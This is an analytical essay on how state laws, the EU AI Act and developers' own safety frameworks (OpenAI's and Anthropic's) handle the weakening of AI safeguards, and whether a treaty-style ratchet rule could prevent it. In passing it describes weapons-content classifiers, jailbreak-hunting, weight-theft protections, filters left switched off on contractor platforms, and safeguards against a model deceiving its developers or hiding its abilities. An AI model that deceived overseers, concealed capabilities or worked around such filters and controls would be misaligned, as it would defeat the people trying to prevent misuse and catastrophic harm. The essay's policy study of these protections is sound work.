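The main duties in SB 53 apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires these companies to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators. But the law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards a company must use, so ℓ is very low.

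Before SB 53, the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature made publication compulsory because some companies disclosed too little. California therefore locked in a practice that had gone beyond what the law required, but it did this by passing a law for the whole industry. A ratchet would have automatically bound each company to what it was already doing.

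A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the new version to be as safe as the old one. It also sets no standard for the justification, so a company could justify dropping a safeguard by explaining that it was too expensive. Nor does the law define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out.

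The 30 days appear to run from the date of the change, so a California developer could weaken its framework, release a model under the new rules and publish them afterwards. Vietnam, by contrast, had to give other governments 90 days' notice before it tightened a restriction under its CPTPP exception. The state could argue that the developer was still bound by the version on its website when it released the model, but the law does not settle the point.

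In the biological weapons example, the developer could remove the pre-release test from its framework, as long as it published the change and a reason. It could stop the monthly tests without telling anyone. It would break the law if it skipped the pre-release test while its framework still included it, or if it claimed to run monthly tests after it had stopped. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

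SB 53 also protects safety staff who report violations to the state's Attorney General. Stopping the monthly tests would not be a violation, so an employee who reported it would be protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public.

### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's rule on revisions almost word for word. It requires slightly more of the framework itself, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic.

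New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this power as broad and notes that the department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity. Because the Act expressly mentions additional reporting requirements, the office could probably make developers report when they drop a safeguard. A rule forbidding them from dropping it would be harder to justify, since the Act sets no minimum safeguards for such a rule to implement.

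The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and may see unredacted documents. It then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

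These audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. If a developer properly removed its biological weapons test in March, an auditor who arrived in December would have no breach to report and no reason to check whether the monthly tests had continued.

The federal government may challenge these laws. President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July 2026 the law firm Wilson Sonsini reported that neither the California nor the New York law had faced a federal challenge, but thought Illinois's might be more vulnerable to one because of the audits. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

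In all three states, only the Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer breaks its framework. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under these laws. Unlike Mobil in its dispute with Canada, a person who believes a developer has broken its framework has to persuade a state official to act.

### Europe's separate duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, regardless of what they have promised. A developer that weakened its safety framework too far could therefore break European law even if it published the change and followed the new version. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission could fine developers of these models from August 2026. Developers can choose to show compliance by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

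OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, shows how the Code can make an extra safeguard harder to drop. Before OpenAI releases a model, it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that judgment wrong. If it later has good reason to think the basis for the judgment has been "materially undermined", it will reassess the risk and update its report on the model.

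Suppose OpenAI justified releasing a model partly because it repeated its tests for biological weapons risks every month. If it stopped the tests, it might have to reconsider whether the risk was still acceptable, but only because its justification had relied on them. This constraint is weaker than a ratchet, because OpenAI could replace the tests with another safeguard or conclude that the model was safe enough without them.

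The Code also calls for a framework to be "state-of-the-art". If most developers adopted monthly tests, a company without them would find it harder to claim that its framework met that standard. One company's extra measures could therefore eventually raise the standard for all developers, but only if others copied them. If its competitors had never started monthly tests, a company could stop its own with little risk of falling short of the standard.

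### Deceptive statements under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, so the good-faith exemption in SB 53 has no direct equivalent in FTC cases. A developer that advertised monthly safety tests but did not run them could face a case even if it had no safety framework.

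But a company can normally change a promise for the future if it stops advertising the old one. The exception is for people who have already relied on the old promise. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, with renting out customers' details that it had collected under a promise not to. The company had rewritten its privacy policy, but the FTC objected when it applied the new policy to information it already held.

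That resembles the part of Vietnam's exception protecting foreign firms that had already acted on a looser rule. It would be difficult to extend to AI safeguards against catastrophes, because Gateway's customers had handed over their details under the old policy, while most people a biological weapon might harm have bought nothing from the developer and never read its framework.

### Clauses that let a developer match its rivals

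In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

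There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can get the same help from a competitor's model, an expensive safeguard on OpenAI's model prevents little harm and may drive ordinary customers to the less careful company.

By the same argument, the third condition is easier to meet when the rival's safeguards are weaker. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could cut its own to 4 and argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, because anyone it had been refusing could already use the other model. The fourth condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay above the rival's, which would at least stop two developers with the same clause from taking turns to undercut each other, although OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

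In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It also expected to revise the framework as it learned more.

These clauses could affect companies' obligations under the state laws. If a company includes one in the framework it publishes to comply with SB 53, it can argue that it is following the framework when it lowers a safeguard in response to a rival. It might then not have to publish a modification or a justification.

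### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no clause about rivals. The company's legal department oversees changes to the framework and presents the important ones to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI promises to publish these changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, as SB 53 requires, but does not promise to keep the framework as strict as it is now.

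OpenAI now names this framework as its official one under SB 53. When OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company said the older Preparedness Framework would continue to cover internal practices that go beyond the law. The new framework has many flexible phrases, such as "appropriate safety mitigations", and OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. As a result, the framework contains few promises specific enough for the state to prove that OpenAI has broken them.

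A developer's binding commitments can be less strict than its actual practice, as a government's can under the GATS. OpenAI can hold itself to a stricter standard in its Preparedness Framework without necessarily making that standard enforceable. It also has an ordinary reason for having two documents, since European and Californian law define the relevant risks and models differently from OpenAI's own system.

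The separation may not protect OpenAI completely. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description, whatever OpenAI calls it. The newer document also refers readers to the older one for details of how the company decides on releases. The law's ban on misleading statements covers anything OpenAI says about managing catastrophic risk, in either document.

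### Two complaints against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against the model itself going rogue, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified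 the meaning in the safety report.

An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gives the Midas Project some support. It described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). But it also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and it did not address the argument about working alone for long periods.

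OpenAI's defence raises a problem for the state laws even if its reading was right. A company that can decide what its framework means when it reports on a new model has little need to amend the framework. SB 53 does not define a material modification, so it is unclear when a clarification becomes a change that the company has to justify.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have become public since. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims to have found a pattern across the industry, in which companies seem to set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. No court has tested that claim, and the group's job is to look for violations.

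The complaint also shows how a developer can indirectly create a duty by exceeding its framework. OpenAI classified the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence, and this exposed it to a dispute over every safeguard that came with the classification. If it had waited for that evidence, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. Anthropic had taken a similar precautionary step in May 2025.

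After the Hugging Face break-in, critics made the opposite complaint, that OpenAI had classified a model too low. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) in July that the model involved seemed to meet the criteria for a Critical classification, which would have required stronger safeguards before development continued. The founder of the Midas Project agreed.

In August OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical and called it the first model to receive that designation, so it had not accepted the critics' view that the earlier model should have been classified as Critical.

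## Anthropic's precautionary safeguards of May 2025 under a ratchet rule

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, though it was not sure the model needed them. It kept the right to remove the safeguards, and it has since rewritten the framework they came from. A ratchet rule could have restricted both removing the safeguards and rewriting the framework.

### The filters and the protected weights

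Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 added protection against more sophisticated attackers, though not against states.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the new filters, which are smaller AI systems called classifiers. They check users' requests and the model's answers during a conversation, and block material that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them to block long, detailed assistance rather than single facts such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic also searched past conversations for misuse and paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

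The other half of ASL-3 protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run Opus 4 without the filters. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so a slower transfer gives security staff more time to notice and stop a theft.

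### Was ASL-3 optional?

The policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It also required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic had not determined was far enough below that threshold.

Anthropic called its decision a precaution because its policy let it apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. It later explained that, given Opus 4's test results, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model had this ability. But in that case the policy arguably made ASL-3 compulsory, so Anthropic may have exceeded its promises by less than it seemed, or not at all.

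Anthropic also wrote that it might "remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

On 14 May, about a week before the release, Anthropic had made the security half of ASL-3 easier to meet. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very skilled employees under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

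The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using an unfiltered model, and thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause that. Few employees could steal the weights, so it considered the extra risk small. But a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unfiltered copy.

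*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay published as news of the ASL-3 decision broke, accused the company of retreating from its promises. The change removed no protection already in use, because Anthropic had not applied ASL-3 to any released model before, but it lowered the standard that Anthropic had to meet when it first used ASL-3.

### Nine versions in less than three years

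| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set safety levels and promised a pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced detailed lists of safeguards with general goals; allowed six months between full tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
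| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 and 3.2 | April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again; let Anthropic show fully unredacted risk reports to fewer staff |

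Some of these changes relaxed rules that had worked badly. In 2024 Anthropic missed its three-month deadline for a round of tests by three days, and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of revisions that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

The largest change came in February 2026, with Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them in time, as the research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 kept a list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. The more demanding measures became recommendations for the whole industry, which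 Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave these reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive. Governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and it doubted that one company could build the safeguards that future models would need.

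Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a developer must sometimes relax its rules, because rules that can never be loosened cannot be strict. But he thinks Anthropic changes its rules too easily, and that the bar for changing them should be especially high when a model is about to cross a threshold. He wants developers to honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it did no harm.

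The threshold for novel weapons illustrates his complaint. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepted in August that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, but found that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

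### A promise to maintain or improve

Anthropic's promises in version 3.4 set a standstill at the level of May 2025. The company promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections and to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it introduced with Opus 4.

The next paragraph of the policy is closer to a ratchet. It promises "equally or more robust measures over time", but does not specify whether Anthropic must match its 2025 filters or its latest ones. A footnote describes the whole column as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, which makes it harder to treat either sentence as a separate promise.

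The policy also covers safeguards that Anthropic never promised to adopt. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in one of its regular risk reports, it must keep to the description or report noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Under these terms, a developer that described monthly weapons tests in such a report could stop them but would have to disclose that it had, which American state law does not require. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses a separate document to comply with California's law, so the state might find this promise hard to enforce.

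### The filters after 2025

Anthropic did not always apply its safeguards as it had described them. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have blocked. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that could not be attributed to its own teams or to deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

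Anthropic first made the filters on its public products much broader and then narrowed them. It launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter, and the number of biology questions it diverted fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The retrained filter still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

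Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also announced that the cybersecurity filters would trigger about 60% less often, partly because Anthropic now let users search for software vulnerabilities. Vetted scientists and security specialists could use the same model with looser filters, under the name Mythos 5.1.

In November 2026 Anthropic took another precaution. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. A few days earlier, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold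 by July.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy requires a delay only in limited situations that depend on Anthropic's competitors.

### A thought experiment with the treaty formula

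Applying the CPTPP's ratchet formula to Anthropic is a thought experiment, because no treaty or law binds the company in the way the CPTPP binds governments. The imagined rule would also work in the opposite direction, since it would stop Anthropic from becoming less safe, whereas the CPTPP's ratchet stops governments from becoming more restrictive.

The formula measures conformity with a general duty, so the rule needs such a duty. Suppose every developer had to prevent its models from helping anyone carry out a mass-casualty attack and prevent the theft of the models' weights. Anthropic's policy accepts some risk, for example from insiders, so it falls short of both duties. The policy would therefore be the listed measure, like Canada's Accord Act in the Newfoundland case.

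The decision to use ASL-3 for Opus 4 would be a subordinate measure, much like the regulator's approval of an oil field's benefits plan. Since version 2.0, the policy has set general goals for ASL-3 and left the details to later decisions, as the Accord Act did for research spending.

As before, *f*ₜ stands for the developer's promise and *p*ₜ for its practice, here for a single model. Under both readings in *Mobil*, an amendment to the policy must satisfy

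*f*ₜ ≥ *f*ₜ₋₁.

Sands compared a new subordinate measure only with the listed law, so his reading requires *p*ₜ ≥ *f*ₜ. The majority also compared it with earlier decisions for the same project, which adds a second condition:

*p*ₜ ≥ max(*p*₀, …, *p*ₜ₋₁) − *m*.

Here *m* is the same undefined margin as in the Newfoundland case.

| Anthropic's decision | The majority's reading | Sands's reading |
|---|---|---|
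| Removes ASL-3 from Opus 4 after finding it well below the threshold | Probably allowed, because Anthropic reserved this right | Allowed |
| Removes the limits on outgoing data but still meets the ASL-3 standard | Blocked if the loss of protection exceeds the margin | Allowed |
| Releases a new model under ASL-2 | Probably allowed if the policy permits it | Allowed if the policy permits it |
| Retunes Fable 5's filter | Depends on how much more harmful material gets through | Allowed if the filter is as robust as those of 2025 |
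| Excludes more insiders from the policy itself | Blocked | Blocked |

### One model or all later ones?

Sands reads the May 2025 decision as setting no new minimum for any model. The policy allowed Anthropic to remove ASL-3 from Opus 4 only if it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and its tests could not settle such questions. Uncertainty could therefore have kept the safeguards in place without a ratchet.

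On the majority's reading, the decision would become part of the listed measure, including its more than 100 security controls and the right to "remove or adjust" them. A tribunal would probably respect that right, which the Newfoundland benefits plans did not contain. But Anthropic reserved the right only in case it found Opus 4 to be below the threshold, so it could not have relied on that right to drop a safeguard because the safeguard was expensive.

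Neither reading clearly extends the new minimum to later models. The majority made its comparison field by field, and a new field would have had no earlier plan to compare against. If each model counts as a separate project, Anthropic would have to keep strong filters on Opus 4 but could set a new minimum for its successor. That would be strange for a safety rule, since the successor would usually be more capable and so more dangerous.

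The analogy with oil fields is weak. The majority was protecting companies that had invested in particular fields, whereas a safety rule would protect the public, who face much the same danger whichever model an attacker uses. A tribunal might therefore treat all releases of models that can answer biology questions as one continuing activity. The May 2025 decision would then bind Anthropic for every later model.

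The promise in version 3.4 makes this question less important, because it is in the policy itself and applies to AI systems with a given ability, whatever their name. Since July 2026 at the latest, even Sands's reading would therefore have required filters as robust as those of 2025 on every model above the threshold. The two readings would still differ over anything stronger, such as the filter that Fable 5 had at launch.

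### Would retuning a filter count as a decrease?

The hypothetical duty is to prevent attacks, so changing a filter would reduce conformity only if the change let more harmful requests through. Allowing a student to ask about cell division would not do that. Nor would the filter conform better just because it blocked more biology questions.

A filter of this kind can give each request a score and block those above a cut-off. If a developer only raises the cut-off, the filter blocks fewer harmless requests, but it cannot block more harmful ones and will usually block fewer. Retraining changes the scores, so a retrained filter can block fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the filter on new examples.

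Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter receives 100,000 biology questions, of which 100 are harmful.

| Filter | Harmless questions blocked | Harmful questions missed | Decrease under the strict formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 40,000 | 1 | – |
| Retuned, result A | 6,000 | 1 | No |
| Retuned, result B | 6,000 | 2 | Yes |

In the second result, 34,000 more people get a useful answer and one more harmful request gets through. If the policy itself set the filter's strength, this change would be an amendment, and the treaty formula would block it because the formula contains no margin and does not weigh benefits to other users. The majority's test for subordinate measures might allow the change, depending on the size of *m*. Sands would compare the filter with the policy's 2025 minimum, which Fable 5's retuned filter probably meets easily because it still blocks whole fields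 of research.

Nobody outside Anthropic could tell which result describes the real change, because the company published the 85% fall in diverted questions but no figure for harmful requests missed. It said only that the new filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

Even a good test might miss some of the protection lost when a filter is narrowed. Anthropic acknowledges that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and that its launch filter deliberately blocked some questions that were very likely harmless. An attacker who invents a new disguise is more likely to get past a narrower filter, but earlier tests would not have included that disguise.

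### Replacing a safeguard with a better one

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the outsiders it pays. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that Anthropic compared the system with programs that paid people to break its biological weapons filters from April to September. Anthropic did not announce an end to those payments, but suppose it stopped them and relied on the new system.

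The formula should allow this if the comparison was sound. Both methods serve the duty to prevent misuse, so the gain from one can offset the loss of the other, and the policy conforms to that duty no less than before. The majority objected to the Newfoundland Guidelines partly because they were a different approach, but also because they increased the burden on the companies. A different approach that protects people at least as well should pass. Sands would reach the same answer more directly, because version 3.4 allows the details of ASL-3 to change if the protection is equally strong.

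The evidence remains a difficulty because Anthropic made the comparison itself, and outsiders may find unusual jailbreaks that neither method found during those months. A tribunal that doubted the result could treat the end of the payments as a loss and the new system as a separate improvement.

A trade-off between the two duties is less likely to pass. If Anthropic weakened the security of its weights and strengthened its filters by the same amount, a thief could copy the model and run it without filters. Under the treaty formula, a tribunal would probably judge the two changes separately.

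### Changes to the policy itself

Both readings give the same result for amendments to the policy, which is where the formula would have restricted Anthropic most. If the rule had applied before 14 May 2025, excluding more insiders from the standard would have reduced conformity with the duty to prevent theft. Anthropic's argument that theft by insiders adds little to the risk of an attack would not have helped, because it concerns the other duty. If the rule had started on 15 May, the weaker standard would have been the baseline. New Zealand used the same kind of timing gap in the opposite direction when it added restrictions just before the CPTPP took effect.

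Version 3.0 would also have failed, because it made part of Anthropic's promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards depend on other developers. Anthropic could have argued that there was little to weaken because it had never defined most of the higher safety levels, but this promise was definite. The new risk reports and outside reviews improved transparency, but under a duty to prevent attacks, that would not make up for lost protection. The formula has no exception for good reasons, so it would not have mattered whether Anthropic was right that a careful developer cannot act alone. The formula would also have blocked lengthening the gap between tests from three months to six if that gave less protection.

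### Which practice counts as the starting point?

A treaty tribunal can read the earlier version of a law, but a developer's earlier practice can be hard to establish, as the case of Anthropic's contractor platforms shows. For eleven months, the company's description of its filters was wrong without its knowledge, because those platforms had no filter. A ratchet rule based on Anthropic's actual practice would have had no filter there to preserve, while a rule based on its announcements would have put the company in breach from the first day.

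The two readings would differ most over the pause of November 2026. The policy does not seem to require the pause, so on Sands's reading Anthropic could start releasing models again at any time. On the majority's reading, the pause could become part of the listed measure, and ending it would be a large reduction in safety. Anthropic's best answer would be that it paused only until its safeguards caught up, so resuming then would follow the original decision. It would have to show that they had caught up, which nobody can require it to do today. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the company's latest voluntary measures first steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

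## What a safety ratchet would lead developers to do, and how it could be drafted

Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary measures, which raises the question of how permanent they should be. Nobody appears to have published a proposal that copies the treaty ratchet clause for AI safety, but several proposals share some of its features.

### Proposals that come close

The nearest equivalent is in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better and the cost is comparable. GovAI encourages other companies to make the same promise, because it could support a "race to the top". But the promise doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping the safeguards it adopts.

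Other proposals leave the decision to regulators. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) recommended that regulators draw on the best commitments made by any company when setting standards for all companies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first policies of this kind in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, hoped for something similar. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a law can more easily require what developers already do than something no developer has tried. California took this approach when it made safety frameworks compulsory.

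*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses AI chips with built-in limits on their use, considers a "ratchet" rule that would allow those limits only to become more permissive over time. This rule works in the same direction as the treaty clause, and in the opposite direction to a rule that stops developers from dropping safeguards.

### The case for a ratchet

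The best evidence that developers retreat from their promises is Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), which compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in a way that mattered, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less binding document.

The figure leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added. If each addition counts as an improvement, the share of changes for the worse falls to 48%. But a new reporting promise may not make up for a lost safeguard, so neither percentage measures how much safety changed overall. Language models did much of the coding, and no one besides Zhu coded the changes independently.

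Some of the changes made promises harder to check. Google DeepMind once partly defined its threshold for automated research with an example, a doubling of the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. The later version refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models, but the next version of its framework left outside testing to the company's discretion.

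Companies were also less open about retreats than about improvements. Zhu checked whether someone reading only a company's own account of a revision could tell that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. The reader could not tell for 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones.

A strict ratchet would have blocked many of these retreats, whether or not the company announced them. It would also protect people who act on a developer's promises. A hospital might choose a model because outside experts test each release, and a researcher might join a company because of its safety policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic of the rewrite claimed many people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, even in choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen few specific examples.

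Competitors could benefit too, since a developer may be more willing to pay for a safeguard if it knows its rivals cannot drop theirs. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) modeled a race in which developers could choose to sign binding safety agreements, with penalties for signatories who broke them. These agreements led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario in the model, whereas punishing all risk-taking sometimes led to over-regulation. The result supports a voluntary ratchet, although in practice the companies most likely to drop a safeguard would also be the least likely to join.

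### The case against it

Karnofsky's main objection is that nobody can predict which commitments will still make sense in a few years. A commitment can make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, or the right thing if the commitment turns out to be a bad one.

He gives Anthropic's security work as an example. The company's policy led it to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that they drew effort away from many smaller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. A ratchet would have made it harder to move staff from protecting weights to making those improvements.

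He also says the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic gave in. Under a ratchet, a precautionary finding could bring permanent duties as well as immediate ones, which would increase the temptation to avoid it.

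Karnofsky writes that he would have wanted a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how strongly people would resist later changes. This is the most direct testimony from an AI company that a lock would lead to weaker commitments. But he was defending a rewrite he had led, and the choice he describes is hypothetical. He also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would otherwise have been.

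### Doing less

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control. In the model of Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, a regulator requires a firm to cut its pollution by at least *s* units, without knowing how much the cuts cost. Cutting *q* units costs the firm θ*C*(*q*), where θ is low for an efficient firm. The firm also saves a tax of τ on each unit. If the standard does not force it to go further, it cuts pollution until the next unit would cost as much as the tax saved:

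θ*C*′(*q*) = τ.

An efficient firm may reach this point above the standard. But doing so reveals that its costs are low, and the regulator responds by tightening the standard. A firm that expects this may hide its low costs by doing only what the standard requires.

Suppose, with invented figures, that θ = 1, *C*(*q*) = *q*²/2 and τ = 4. The standard requires a cut of 3 units, but the firm would prefer to cut 4. If it cuts 4, the regulator will require 6 in the next period.

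| What the firm does | Tax saved minus cost, period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts 4, and the regulator then requires 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Cuts 3 both times to hide its low cost | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Cuts 4, and a ratchet then requires 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The firm hides its low cost from a regulator who would demand 6. It has no reason to hide it under a ratchet, which only holds the firm to what it has already done. If its costs never changed, it would choose 4 again anyway.

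A ratchet discourages extra effort when a safeguard's burdens or benefits may change. A safeguard that is a small burden today may badly slow down the next AI model or turn out not to work. The developer then faces the same problem as in the earlier model of reversible and locked reforms, where a locked reform needed a higher chance of success to be worth trying.

Ambec and Coria tested their theory on Swedish rules for nitrogen oxides, a type of air pollution. Local regulators updated standards more often, and tightened them more, for firms that paid a national pollution tax than for exempt firms. This suggests that regulators used what they learned, but it does not show that firms held back.

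Two other theories predict that companies will still exceed the rules. Stanford GSB (2019) describes research on companies that do so to reduce public support for stricter regulation. A ratchet weakens this motive, because the company's voluntary measures would themselves become binding on it. Denicolo (2008) suggests that a firm may instead exceed the rules to bring about stricter regulation, by showing that compliance is cheap. An AI developer with unusually cheap safeguards might want stricter regulation if it burdened rivals more, but a ratchet that binds only that developer would not give it this advantage.

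The best evidence of states holding back under treaty ratchets is New Zealand's choice in 2024 to relax its criteria for foreign investments but not the scope of its screening. A developer might similarly loosen or tighten a safeguard within a broad policy and avoid any change that looked permanent.

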